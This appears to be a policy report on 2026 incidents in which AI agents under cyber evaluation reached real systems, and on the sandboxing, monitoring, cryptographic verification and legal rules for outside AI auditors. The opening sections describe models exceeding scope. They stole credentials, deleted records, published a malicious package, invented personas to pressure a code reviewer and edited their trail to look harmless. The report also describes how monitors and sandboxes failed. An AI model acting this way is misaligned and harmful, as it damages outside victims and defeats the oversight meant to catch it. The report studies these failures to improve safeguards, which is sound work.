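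| Opus 4.7 | 4 | Took credentials and user data from a real company and deleted records | Never stopped because the company was real |
| Mythos 5 | 1 | Published a malicious package that ran on 15 real systems, then entered a security company's database | The software repository removed the package after about an hour |
| Internal research model | 1 | Scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application | Stopped after deciding the target was real |

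In July, Anthropic had said only that Opus 4.7 had reached a database with several hundred rows of real data. It had not mentioned the deleted records.

Neither of the two victims that Anthropic had reached by 30 July had noticed the intrusion. Anthropic started looking only after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in. Before that, it had generally reviewed a sample of transcripts after each evaluation. Six runs in 141,006 is about 1 in 23,500, so a random sample of 1,000 would have had about a 4% chance of including any of them.

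The same fault affected Irregular's other clients. OpenAI (2026) disclosed that one of its models had attacked a real website with the same name as the fictional target. Meta reported a similar case, according to The Record's *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more*.

### Open internet at the AI Security Institute

AISI ran seven models a total of 122 times on two simulated networks, according to its *Incident Report* (2026). It gave the agents internet access so that they could download tools and work under the same conditions as a human attacker, and it switched off the developers' filters against hacking. In 10 of the runs, agents took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two.

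In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project. It invented several people to pressure the volunteer who reviewed changes, and when someone challenged it in public, it edited its earlier activity to look harmless. The reviewer refused the code. AISI found no real-world harm, but it admits that in several cases harm was only narrowly avoided and that this depended on people being careful.

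AISI's security team noticed unusual data transfers on 28 July, three days after the behaviour began, and stopped all the runs within about an hour. By comparison, Anthropic's earliest incident went unnoticed for about seven months.

Unauthorised actions occurred in about 8% of AISI's runs. This is a far higher rate than Anthropic found, but the two figures aren't comparable because Anthropic searched many kinds of exercise, while AISI used a hard challenge with internet access in every run. AISI's runs also affected one another, because one agent left accounts and instructions online that later agents found and used.

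### Who was responsible

Irregular ran the environment and chose the company name that turned out to be real. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* attributes the name to human error and says such incidents occurred in fewer than 1 in 10,000 of its advanced simulations. It also says the publicly disclosed incidents came from a single evaluation scenario. This seems to conflict with Anthropic's statement that each of its three July incidents involved a different scenario, unless Irregular means a fault that all three scenarios shared.

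In The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem*, Alan Woodward, a computer scientist at the University of Surrey, objects that Irregular offers three explanations for using a real site's name: its check failed, the site was obscure, or the site appeared after Irregular had designed the exercise. Irregular now proposes rechecking names before each run, which would directly fix only the last of these.

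Anthropic could have checked the connection before the tests or watched the logs while they ran. It says it is approaching the fixes "as if the responsibility were ours alone", but that doesn't establish what each company was supposed to do. In a letter to Anthropic, US Representative Greg Casar asked whether anyone had collected the network logs and whose job it was to read them (Casar, 2026). He also complained that Anthropic's reply to an earlier letter had not addressed a question about unusual activity. Neither company would have caught the problem if each assumed that the other was watching.

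The models are also partly at fault, to varying degrees. The early Opus 4.6 has the strongest mitigating circumstances. *Anthropic Reveals Yet Another Cybersecurity Incident* (Muncaster, 2026) reports that it accidentally made its own target unreachable and tried to abandon the task, but a fault in the testing software kept it going. It tried to give up seven more times. But nothing forced it to break into someone else's machine, which it said it believed was part of the exercise.

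AISI's runs are better evidence that the choice of model matters, since all seven models faced the same two networks with open internet access. Mythos 5 acted without authorisation in 9 of its 43 runs, Sol in 1 of 35, and the other five models in none of 44. The comparison is imperfect because agents reused one another's work and some of the other models may have lacked the skill to do the same things.

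AISI takes responsibility for the test conditions. It says it had once judged open internet access an acceptable risk and did not revisit that judgement quickly enough as models improved. It had not told the agents how they could use the internet, and in some runs a mistake in the instructions made it look as if they could complete the task only by going outside the permitted scope. But some agents misbehaved even when they had everything they needed, so the mistake can't fully explain the misbehaviour.

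Even when a model misbehaves, its developer is responsible for having trained it, and the evaluator is responsible for the design of the test. People test unreleased models because they don't yet know what the models will do, so a test that is safe only if the model behaves well is badly designed. It is probably fairest to blame Irregular and Anthropic jointly for the open connection, AISI for its own lack of controls, and the developers for how their models behaved once online.

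### New conditions for outside testers

Leaving the safeguards on would have prevented much of this. Anthropic found that the filters on its public model Fable 5 would have blocked the three incidents it disclosed in July. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that ChatGPT's usual instructions and supporting software can reduce the models' tendency to attack infrastructure more than 100-fold in the test behind that break-in. But leaving every safeguard on would bring back the refusals that spoil the test. The alternative is to let the model attempt the task while isolating it from everything else.

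Anthropic paused outside hacking tests of its unreleased models for "several weeks", as Reuters reported, and had resumed them by 31 August. Anthropic now asks every organisation that tests such models with reduced hacking safeguards to commit to a set of practices.

The test should run in an isolated environment with no internet access by default. The environment's only outside connection should be to the interface that carries requests to the model, and the evaluator should verify this before every evaluation. If a test needs the internet, Anthropic will work with the evaluator to decide whether they can reliably detect and halt a model that goes out of bounds.

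Before testing starts, the evaluator should have the model try to escape, under close supervision and with instructions to stop and report if it succeeds. The evaluator should also confirm that the task has a solution. OpenAI's experience supports this check. During the Hugging Face attack, 93% of the tasks its agents discussed on their message board came from a group of 198 that none of its models had ever solved. But the check would not have helped with the early Opus 4.6, because that model broke its target after the run had started.

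The instructions should list what the model may attack and say "You should not access the internet" rather than "You do not have internet access". If the connection turns out to be open, the prohibition is still clear, but the claim that there is no access becomes false and may lead the model to conclude that the internet it has found is fake.

Finally, a monitor should follow the model's reasoning, actions and network traffic during the run, and alert a person and end the exercise if the model leaves the permitted area. This would have shortened AISI's incident considerably, unless the monitor had accepted the model's reasoning that nothing was real, as one of Anthropic's own monitors did.

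Harpreet Sidhu, a security specialist at Accenture, says in *5 Things To Know On Anthropic Claude Autonomous Hack* (Alspach, 2026) that tests need a "true air gap", meaning no connection at all. That is difficult when the model runs on the developer's servers and the evaluator works elsewhere. Someone would have to put the weights inside the sealed environment, and if that environment were at the evaluator's office, the evaluator would hold a copy worth stealing.

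OpenAI's response on 4 August was less definite. It promised to review its approach to outside testing in the coming weeks, including how it identifies risky evaluations, handles requests for internet access or lower safeguards, and sets rules for isolating, monitoring and stopping tests. These are sensible topics, but OpenAI committed only to reviewing them. Later that month it announced firm requirements, such as monitoring the reasoning of its strongest models whenever they use tools in training or evaluations, but these were for its own research.

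AISI now requires its staff to justify internet access for each evaluation and is building live monitoring. It may have fewer Anthropic models to test under these controls. ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* relays a Financial Times report that Anthropic did not let AISI test that model before its September release, the first time it had withheld one. Nobody has confirmed the reason, so linking this to the incident would be a guess.

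### Small evaluators

Sealed environments, escape tests and live monitors cost money, and most of that cost doesn't depend on how many evaluations a group runs. Suppose they cost $300,000 a year. A company that runs 60 evaluations a year would pay $5,000 per evaluation, while a university team that runs three would pay $100,000. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) describes the leading evaluators as a handful of small groups, mostly nonprofits, with no settled source of funding. Strict conditions could therefore leave the work to a few rich companies.

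The objection is a good one, but its scope is limited because Anthropic's conditions concern hacking tests with reduced safeguards. A team that studies political bias in the public version of Claude doesn't have to meet them.

For those who do, a shared provider could build one well-tested, isolated environment and rent it to many small teams, which would bring their own tasks and judge the results themselves. Anthropic's conditions apply in full where partners use their own test environments or agents, so a team that rented a suitable environment might have much less to build.

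Irregular was already supplying test environments to several companies, so its failure shows how one provider's mistake can affect all of its clients. It declined to tell The Record whether any other clients were affected. The failure also counts against the idea that only small evaluators are unsafe, since EDRM (2026) reports that Irregular raised $80 million in 2025 at a valuation of $450 million.

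Better contracts could reduce that danger. The SC Media commentary *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right* proposes that providers keep a dated record of every run, including its network settings and safeguards. They would have to warn every customer whose tests used a faulty environment, even if the fault came to light in someone else's test. Customers could also ask whether their past runs were affected. Small customers would benefit most, since the leading AI companies can usually get such answers already.

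AI companies could provide the environments, which would be cheaper for evaluators but would let a company see the test before its model is tested. An independent or public provider would avoid this problem. Whoever provides the environment, the evaluator should still check that it is sealed, because Anthropic relied on its partner's configuration and wrongly believed the environment was sealed.

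A provider can't give evaluators more time, though. Irregular says it typically has 48 to 72 hours to complete an evaluation that involves thousands of simulations. Anthropic would ideally like partners to spend a long time testing the environment before they begin. If AI companies keep allowing only two or three days, evaluators of any size will have to cut short either the safety checks or the evaluation itself.

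## Technical limits on what an auditor can take or change

Technical barriers can stop an auditor from taking the model or changing the copy that the public uses. The main options are a supervised room on the developer's premises, an interface that runs the auditor's analysis on the developer's servers, a trusted execution environment, and a cryptographic proof. The later options in this list generally require less trust between the developer and the auditor, but they are harder to use on the largest models.

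### A supervised room

The developer puts a test copy of the model on computers in a room it controls, with no internet connection and no way to attach a storage device. Auditors leave their phones outside and work with a member of staff present. Anything they want to take away, including handwritten notes, goes through a check for secrets first. Casper and colleagues count secure research environments like this among the ways to give auditors white-box access without leaks.

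This arrangement suits open-ended work because auditors can follow up a strange result immediately, inspect the activations behind it, and ask an engineer on site what might explain it. The risk to the developer is that an auditor could leave with whatever they can remember or secretly record. No one could memorise a trillion weights, but an auditor might memorise a training recipe, which may fit on one page. The main burden is the time the work takes, including that of the staff who supervise.

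The auditor also has to trust the developer, which set up the computers, can record every keystroke, and could have loaded a better-behaved model than the one it sells. The METR and Apollo Research teams inside Anthropic and OpenAI use a looser version of this arrangement, so it is practical even for the most advanced models.

### Running the analysis next to the model

An interface gives a remote auditor the "de facto white-box" access that Casper and colleagues describe. The auditor writes a small program that might run 10,000 prompts through the model, record the activations at one layer, train a probe on them and report its accuracy. The interface checks that the program uses only permitted operations. The developer's servers then run it on a test copy of the model, and a filter checks the size and type of the results before sending them back.

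Tlaie and Farrell point to NNsight and the National Deep Inference Fabric as existing tools for studying the insides of large models remotely. Researchers use them on models whose weights are already public, which shows that the method works but not that it would protect secret weights. The main burden on the developer would be the engineering work of connecting the interface to its own serving software and testing it for flaws.

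The interface should also limit what auditors can change. If they fine-tune the model, the new version should stay in a sandbox with no connection to the servers the public uses, and the developer should delete it when the audit ends.

### A limit on exports

Tlaie and Farrell recommend isolating the network and restricting how fast data can leave it, which makes a large theft slow and easier to notice. Suppose a model has a trillion weights stored at one byte each, or 1 TB in total. If only 1 GB can leave the servers each day, copying the whole model takes about 1,000 days, by which time it would probably be obsolete.

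The same cap would obstruct an honest audit if the auditor had to export the raw data. A model with a width of 10,000 produces 10,000 activations per token at each layer. At two bytes each, one layer's activations for a million tokens come to 20 GB, which is 20 days' allowance. Exporting a hundred layers' activations would take more than five years. The analysis therefore has to run where the data is held, and only summaries should leave. A simple probe for one layer has about 10,000 numbers, so it is about a millionth the size of the activations used to train it.

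| What leaves | Size | Time at 1 GB a day |
|---|---|---|
| A simple probe for one layer | 20 KB | About 2 seconds |
| The model's final matrix, with a vocabulary of 200,000 | 2 GB | 2 days |
| One layer's activations for a million tokens | 20 GB | 20 days |
| All the weights | 1 TB | 1,000 days |

The cap works best against theft of the whole model. A thief who compresses the weights to half a byte each needs 500 days instead of 1,000, and ten accounts with separate caps could copy the uncompressed file in 100 days. The cap should therefore apply to all accounts combined and limit the total copied during the audit as well as the daily rate.

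Limiting how fast data can leave the system does almost nothing to protect small secrets. A system prompt, a description of a training method or a list of prompts that defeat the filters could still leave in under a second, so reviewers have to check the results for them. Adding random noise to the results can help hide individual training examples, but it may also hide the rare failures the auditor is looking for.

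### The mutual privacy problem

An interface protects the developer much better than it protects the auditor, because the developer's servers have to read the auditor's queries to run them. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (Bucknall, Trager and Osborne, 2025) argues that most proposals for secure audits neglect this problem.

They define the privacy problem with sets. Let *P*(M) be the information that the model's owner wants to hide, and *R*(E) the information that the evaluator needs from the owner. There is a privacy problem if the two sets overlap. Similarly, *P*(E) is the information that the evaluator wants to hide, and *R*(M) is the information that the owner needs from the evaluator. The problem is mutual if both *P*(M) ∩ *R*(E) and *P*(E) ∩ *R*(M) are non-empty.

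Weights and training data usually belong to the first overlap. The second is less obvious because a developer rarely needs to know the test questions themselves. But it does need assurance that the evaluator is following the agreed rules, and the easiest way to get that is to watch the evaluator work, which reveals the questions.

Developers and evaluators both have good reasons for secrecy. Developers' weights could be stolen, and evaluators' questions could leak into a model's training data and spoil the test. The makers of ARC-AGI, a reasoning test, let OpenAI's o3 take only a "semi-private" set of questions because sending questions through a company's interface could expose them. Questions about weapons or hacking may also be dangerous to reveal.

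An evaluator's methods can be worth hiding even when the questions are safe. Volkswagen's cars recognised official emissions tests from signs such as speed and steering wheel position, and polluted more when they weren't being tested. Bucknall and colleagues note that an AI developer wouldn't need such software, because it usually knows when a test is happening and controls the system throughout. Some developers offer not to keep customers' data, but an evaluator can't easily check that they keep the promise.

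It is reasonable to object to hiding the test, because the public can't judge a secret evaluation and a developer who knows the method may be able to improve it. After an early audit by ARC (now METR), Anthropic wrote that it could have helped the auditors find more if it had known their approach. Bucknall and colleagues reply that developers could give most of this help by sharing more about the model. That seems right for technical advice, but sharing more about the model doesn't let anyone catch a badly written question. Publishing some questions after the test would, but those questions couldn't be used again.

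A neutral intermediary could see both the developer's and the auditor's secrets and give each side only what it needs. This requires no new technology, but the developer would have to give up some control, and a thief could find the developer's weights and the auditor's questions in one place.

### Trusted execution environments

A trusted execution environment can in principle keep the auditor from seeing the weights and the developer from seeing the questions, without an intermediary. Its memory stays encrypted, so even the operating system can't read it. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) lists Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP as prominent versions for server processors, and Nvidia's H100 has one for AI work.

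In an audit, the developer and the auditor would first agree on a test program and compute its hash. The developer would then supply the model's weights and the auditor would supply the test questions, both encrypted. The processor would load the program into protected memory and issue a signed attestation containing the hash. Each side would check the attestation and then release its decryption key to the program. The program would run the test, send out the agreed results and erase everything else.

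*Attestable Audits* (Beresford, 2025) proposes a protocol of this kind that publishes the results in a registry, so that users could verify they were talking to a model that had passed. In June 2025, Anthropic and Pattern Labs (now Irregular) outlined a similar way of releasing keys for ordinary use of a model. They called it "just a sketch", according to noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference*.

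The developer's risk depends on what the program may send out. A score between 0 and 100 with one decimal place has 1,001 possible values, so it carries about 10 bits, while 1 TB of weights is 8 trillion bits. Even if the auditor hid malicious code in the program, that code could leak very little per run. But the auditor also learns very little and can't examine the answer behind a surprising score.

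The program could instead send the full answers to the auditor alone. But then the developer couldn't tell whether the auditor was testing a model without safeguards or asking it for help with an attack. The two sides would have to agree beforehand on how to handle this, perhaps by having the program reject certain requests or by letting an intermediary read a sample.

The protection adds little to computing costs. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) cites measurements on an H100 in which the protection reduced throughput by 2.9% with 64 simultaneous requests and by 15.4% with one. An evaluation that normally costs $10,000 in computing would therefore cost about $10,300 to $11,800.

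Model size is a bigger obstacle. An H100 has 80 GB of memory, so a 1 TB model needs at least 13 of them, and the protection must also cover traffic between the chips. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), a report on a May meeting of more than 100 researchers and engineers, says current versions are typically unsuitable for the most powerful models, whose weights take up several terabytes. In 2024, Trask and colleagues gave an early demonstration of a two-way private evaluation. According to Bucknall and colleagues, it could run only standard benchmarks and revealed the model's architecture to the evaluator.

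Both sides also have to trust the chip maker, whose keys make the attestation believable, and anyone who can physically reach the machine. Nvidia excludes "sophisticated physical attacks" from the H100's protection, noze reports. In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the company Synkhronix published such an attack, called TEE.fail. Using equipment that cost less than $1,000, they read the data passing between a server's processor and its memory, extracted attestation keys, and could then fake reports that a machine was protected.

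The machine's location therefore matters. The developer could try to extract the questions or fake the report if the machine is in its data centre, and the auditor could try to extract the weights if it is in the auditor's office. Developers will probably insist on their own data centres, since the weights are usually worth far more than the questions. A tamper-evident enclosure or a neutral building would protect the auditor better.

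### Proving which model gave an answer

A cryptographic proof doesn't depend on the chip maker's honesty. The developer publishes a commitment, a short fingerprint that ties it to one set of weights. After the model answers a question, the developer computes a proof that those weights produce that answer to that question, and anyone can check the proof on an ordinary processor. A zero-knowledge proof does this without revealing anything else about the weights.

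Random tests can check a calculation with less computation than repeating it. Suppose a developer claims that multiplying two tables of numbers, *A* and *B*, gives *C*, and each table has 10,000 rows and columns. Repeating the multiplication in the usual way takes about a trillion steps. A checker can instead pick a random column of numbers, *r*, and compare *A*(*Br*) with *Cr*, which takes about 300 million steps. If *C* is wrong, the two results will almost certainly differ. Real proof systems use more elaborate tests in which the checker never sees the tables.

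These proofs have long been too slow for large models. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) finds that published systems that report a comparison take roughly 10 to 1,000 times as long as the original computation. As recently as March 2026, *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (2026) called zero-knowledge proofs prohibitive and trusted execution environments an efficient alternative.

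In November 2026, Anthropic and academic and industry collaborators released FlashProve, which produces zero-knowledge proofs for a version of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick. That model has 400 billion parameters, about 17 billion of which are active for each token. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026), committing to the weights takes about 39 minutes, and one commitment covers roughly 16 million requests. One H100 can prove about 110 tokens a second, and checking a proof takes about 17 seconds.

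Two other systems from the same month make different compromises. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) proves whole replies from models with about 30 billion parameters but doesn't hide the weights. Song's FlashProve-Next, a separate project, checks random parts of the computation.

| | FlashProve | Sable | FlashProve-Next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest model tested | 400 billion parameters | 32 billion | 0.6 billion with full sampling; more limited tests up to 30 billion |
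| Proving time compared with running the model | 72 to 94 times | 41 to 50 times | About 103 times |
| Size of a proof | 19 MB | 141 MB for 4,096 tokens | 8 MB |
| Hides the weights | Yes | No | Designed to, but the proof of secrecy is incomplete |
| Arithmetic | Integer version of the model | Integer version of the model | The model as served |
| What it checks by default | One token after a passage of text | Every token of a reply | A random sample of the computation |

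The slowdowns aren't directly comparable. For instance, FlashProve's figure is relative to reading a prompt, which takes less computing per token than writing an answer.

Proofs for an entire test can be affordable. Solberg puts the cost at 6.4 cents for a 4,096-token request, so a test of 10,000 such requests would cost $640. It would also occupy one graphics processor for about 11 days and produce 1.4 TB of proofs. But Solberg estimates that about 20,000 proofs of this kind would reveal a closed model's weights, so this test alone would produce half that number. Solberg therefore recommends Sable for open models.

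An auditor could also ask for proofs of only some answers. The developer would have to commit to its records of all 10,000 answers before learning which ones the auditor had picked. If the developer had used a different model for 10% of them, proofs of 100 randomly chosen answers would have a 99.997% chance of exposing at least one substitution. If it had done so for 1%, the chance would be 63%. At FlashProve's slowdown of 72 times, proving 1% of the answers would increase computing time by about 72%. By comparison, Song cites research in which statistical tests of a model's answers failed to detect a substitute used for 20% of requests or fewer.

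FlashProve and Sable each require an exact integer version of the model, but AI chips normally use floating-point numbers, whose rounding depends on the order of the operations. Ticong reports in *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You* that none of 192 ordinary replies matched the integer model's top choice at every token. An honest company could therefore fail a strict check unless it served the integer version to customers, which could reduce the quality of its answers. In one test, Sable's top choice matched the original model's at 86.3% of positions.

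FlashProve-Next tries to solve this by allowing for rounding error, and it wrongly rejected none of 1.85 million blocks of honest computation. If at least half of the computation is wrong, the chance that 105 random checks all miss the errors is at most 1 in 2¹⁰⁵. Even a cheat who could retry 2⁶⁴ times would have only about a 1 in 2⁴¹ chance of success. But a developer who cheats on slightly less than half of the computation is within the default tolerance and can pass every time. Lowering the tolerance to 10% raises the number of checks from 315 to 2,073 and multiplies the work of proving by about 6.6.

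A valid proof also does not establish that the committed weights are the ones the developer advertises. *Hollow-LLM Attack* (2026) points out that a nominally huge model can contain weights that have almost no effect on its output. This matters for claims about a model's size, but less for a safety auditor who has tested the committed model and wants to know only that customers get the same one.

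The developer still has to see the auditor's questions to compute the proofs. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) makes the developer commit to a model before the auditor chooses the test material, so the developer can't adjust that model to suit the test. But the developer could train its next model on the same questions. The proofs covered parts of the computation and took 41 to 59 seconds for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters, and 131 seconds at 13 billion.

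FlashProve comes closest to what auditors of large models need, because a proof could show that customers get the model the auditor tested. But its creators don't promise that the paper, the formally verified protocol and the running code all match. Mint's *What is FlashProve?* reports that Anthropic has announced no plans to use it in its products.

An auditor who can work with the weights in a supervised room can use a less demanding method, rerunning a random sample of recorded requests and comparing the answers. One method that Song describes stores only 258 bytes for every 32 tokens and tolerates normal rounding differences. Rerunning requests takes about as much computing as answering them did, but whoever does it needs access to the weights and the customers' questions.

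### Ordinary controls

Many thefts require only a password that still works, rather than an advanced attack on a chip. Hurel and colleagues recommend technical, procedural and contractual controls, and most of the technical ones are standard practice in computer security.

Under least privilege, an auditor testing refusals can send questions to one model but can't browse the company's storage. Hurel and colleagues suggest limiting interfaces to a defined evaluation task and having staff review the pattern of queries for signs of copying.

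Credentials should expire automatically so a thief can't use an old one. A hardware login key, a small device the auditor plugs in or taps, protects against fake login pages. The key signs a fresh challenge from the website, and the signature is tied to the site's address, so a signature collected by a fake page won't work on the real site.

The developer should send its logs to a separate machine that the auditor can't alter. The auditor also needs protection in case the developer later edits the logs. Tlaie and Farrell suggest a blockchain for this, but with only two parties, it would be simpler for the developer to give the auditor a hash of the log each evening. The auditor could then detect any later change to those entries.

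When the audit ends, someone has to close the auditor's accounts, revoke the keys, collect the devices and delete any fine-tuned copies of the model. Hurel and colleagues recommend a termination checklist and a search for dormant accounts. Trying the old login afterward would be a good final check that access has ended.

Their report makes the developer alone responsible for all the technical controls, including hardware login keys. That seems too narrow, because a developer can require such keys on its own systems but can't secure the laptop an evaluator uses to write up the results.

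The evaluator METR described its own security measures in February 2026. It sorts information into six levels of confidentiality. Only the researchers involved are given facts about an unreleased model, including which company made it, and even among themselves they call the model by an animal codename such as "playful-panda". For each evaluation, METR makes a secret copy of its analysis code that only those researchers can open.

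Staff can log in to METR's central identity system only with FIDO2, the standard behind hardware login keys, and METR's computers run only approved applications. Most systems send their logs to a central monitor that checks for stolen accounts and unusual access. If nobody resolves an alert within 12 hours, it goes to someone more senior or specialised. METR also periodically reviews who still has access, in case its usual procedure for removing access has missed someone.

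New staff at METR practise answering awkward questions about confidential work. METR warns them that calendar entries can appear on the screens outside meeting rooms, and that saying "we don't have access to that model" can reveal which models they do have access to. It also keeps a record of slips and near misses, the kind of data Hurel and colleagues want evaluators to collect.

METR tests and audits its security at least once a year, gets ongoing advice from outside experts, and has a SOC 2 Type I certification. Type I covers the design of an organisation's controls on one date, while Type II also tests whether they worked over a period of months. Attackers stole one of METR's keys to public models the month after it published this account of its security. Before letting an evaluator hold anything more sensitive, a developer should ask for a Type II report.

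## Laws and contracts that open access and restrict its use

A developer can ask an evaluator for proof of good security, but it can usually also refuse to give the evaluator access. A law can compel the developer to give access, limit what people do with it, protect honest auditors from lawsuits, and protect employees who talk to auditors. Few laws do all four. California's SB 53, for example, protects some employees who report dangers but doesn't require companies to give auditors access.

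### What the European Union can demand

The EU's AI Act contains the broadest powers to compel access to general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. The Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce the Act's rules for these models since 2 August 2026.

The AI Office normally starts by requesting information under Article 91. According to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*, a request must state its legal basis and purpose, set a deadline, and warn of fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. The office sent its first requests on 29 August according to Mondaq, or on 24 August according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Some requests went to developers of some of the most advanced models and covered security and independent evaluations. Others went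 to more than 30 companies that hadn't published summaries of their training data.

The office can evaluate the model if the answers aren't enough to judge whether a company complies, or to investigate a systemic risk, meaning a danger of large-scale harm from the most capable models. *Article 92*, in the European Commission's online edition of the act, allows the Commission to appoint independent experts and to request access through an interface or other technical means, "including source code".

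Source code reveals fairly little about a model whose behaviour comes mostly from its weights. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) therefore matters more in practice. It lets the Commission request access to the weights and the computers that host the model, the power to inspect and modify the system's state while it runs, and every level of access that employees have. The Commission must set out its request and the deadline in a formal decision, and the access must be "appropriate to the objectives of the evaluation". As written, this goes beyond what METR's team has at Anthropic, where the model's architecture is off limits.

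The Commission can also make the developer switch off logs that would record the evaluation, as far as needed to protect it. This helps with the privacy problem that Bucknall and colleagues describe, because the developer can't collect the test questions from its logs. But developers also use logs to detect intruders, so if someone steals a Commission evaluator's login while the logs are off, the developer may never find out. A sealed log that only a neutral party can open would be safer than no log.

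Companies that refuse access risk a fine of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to PPC Land's *EU draft reveals how Brussels will probe and fine AI model providers*. In urgent cases, the Commission can keep a model off the market before opening formal proceedings. Edwin Weijdema of the software company Veeam expects more corrective orders than large fines in the first year, according to Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026).

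These powers have two weaknesses. According to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026), the evaluation unit has 36 staff, so it will depend heavily on the experts it appoints. The act also mostly exempts research and testing before a model reaches the market, so the powers may not apply to a model that a company uses only in its own research, like the one behind most of the Hugging Face attack.

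A separate rule covers high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants. National authorities get access to the documentation and data sets they need. Under the European Commission's *Article 74*, they can see the source code only if they need it to assess whether the system complies and if checks based on the data and documentation have failed or proved insufficient. Starting with data and documentation makes sense for a hiring tool, since Goyal and colleagues found that deeper access added little to fairness audits. But the authorities will have little use for the rule for now, because the EU has postponed the requirements they would be checking to December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026).

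The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, but companies can use it to show that they comply with the AI Act. Signatories with the most capable models agree to have independent external evaluators assess those models, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or the company can't find a qualified evaluator. They also agree to give evaluators adequate access, information and time. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI as signatories. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta didn't sign.

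### American promises and bills

In the United States, six companies promised to hire outside auditors in a voluntary accord they signed at the White House on 29 September 2026. Reuters reported in December that the auditors and new internal safety teams must be in place by 31 December, and that minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. The auditors may therefore start work a month before those standards exist.

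Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* points out that the companies still have considerable control over what outsiders see and which risks they investigate. The companies can also choose auditors they do other business with. Anthropic named Accenture as its first embedded evaluator and pays it directly, and the two have run a joint business group since December 2025. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they assess.

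The US House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), or H.R. 9925, would require a yearly audit of any developer that has trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, has over $50 million in revenue, and has spent at least $1 billion on AI over three years. The audit would check whether the developer follows its own safety framework. Developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending would also need a verifier, licensed by the Commerce Department, to judge whether the framework is good enough. The verifier's job is more important because a company with a weak framework could pass the yearly audit just by following it.

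Auditors and verifiers would get timely access to the records, staff and systems "reasonably necessary" for their work. A developer could require the yearly auditor to read material on its premises and forbid copying or note-taking. The developer's security rules for the verifier would have to be "narrowly tailored", and the verifier would have to report any material limit on access. Unlike most of the AI Act, the verification rules explicitly cover models that a company uses only internally.

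The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation per day. A developer that refused access for 60 days could owe $60 million, slightly more than 1% of the top tier's revenue threshold. A rich company might pay that to protect a secret, but a court could also order it to comply.

The bill's original version would have stopped states from adding their own duties on frontier audits and incident reports. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) names laws in California, New York and Illinois as targets. In November, Trahan, one of the two lawmakers who introduced the bill, released an outline that would let stronger state laws remain in force, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* reports that OpenAI supports mandatory audits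 but hasn't endorsed the whole bill.

The bill will lapse if Congress doesn't pass it before the session ends in January 2027. Democrats will control both chambers in the next Congress, and Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) say in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that it is unclear what form Democrats' AI efforts will take.

California's SB 53 is already binding. It requires developers to disclose how much they used outside evaluators, but doesn't require them to use any. Goyal and colleagues note that the Hugging Face break-in didn't trigger the law's duty to report incidents, because the law defines a reportable incident mainly in terms of death, injury and catastrophic risk.

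Some state bills would go further. A New York State Senate bill would have a state office accredit verifiers and set their level of access. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Public Safety and Child Protection Transparency Act*, as introduced, provides for outside audits of large frontier developers. New York City has had a binding audit law since 2023, but it covers only automated hiring tools. An independent auditor compares how the tool treats applicants of different sexes and races, which requires data on the tool's results but no access to the model's internals.

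| Measure | Status in December 2026 | Outside access |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, general-purpose models | Binding | Whatever is appropriate to the evaluation, including weights |
| AI Act, source code of high-risk systems | Binding, but the main requirements start in December 2027 | Source code as a last resort |
| EU Code of Practice | Voluntary | Adequate access for independent evaluators |
| White House accord | Voluntary | Outside auditors by 31 December |
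| FRONTIER Act | Proposed | Whatever is reasonably necessary |
| California's SB 53 | Binding | None required |
| New York verifier bill | Proposed | A level set by a state office |
| Illinois bill, as introduced | Proposed | Outside audits of large developers |
| New York City's hiring law | Binding | Data for a yearly bias audit |

### Limits on what the holder may do

EU officials must not reveal professional secrets, even after they leave their jobs. Under Article 78 of the AI Act, authorities may request only the data they strictly need, and must protect it and delete it when they no longer need it. Similar duties apply to the outside experts the Commission appoints. The Commission must check their security before appointing them and can dismiss them if that security declines.

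The Commission must also consider whether an expert has had a contract with any AI provider in the previous 12 months. This rule is a sensible guard against bias, but it could count against the most experienced evaluators, such as METR, which has unpaid agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI. The rule doesn't automatically exclude anyone, so the Commission will have to decide how much an unpaid agreement matters.

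People outside the European Commission can also see the secrets it obtains. If the Commission accuses a company of breaking the act, that company's outside lawyers and technical experts can usually read the whole file, including documents from other companies. The Commission can make them read it on its premises. If they take a job with the accused company or one of its competitors within three years of the investigation, they have to report it.

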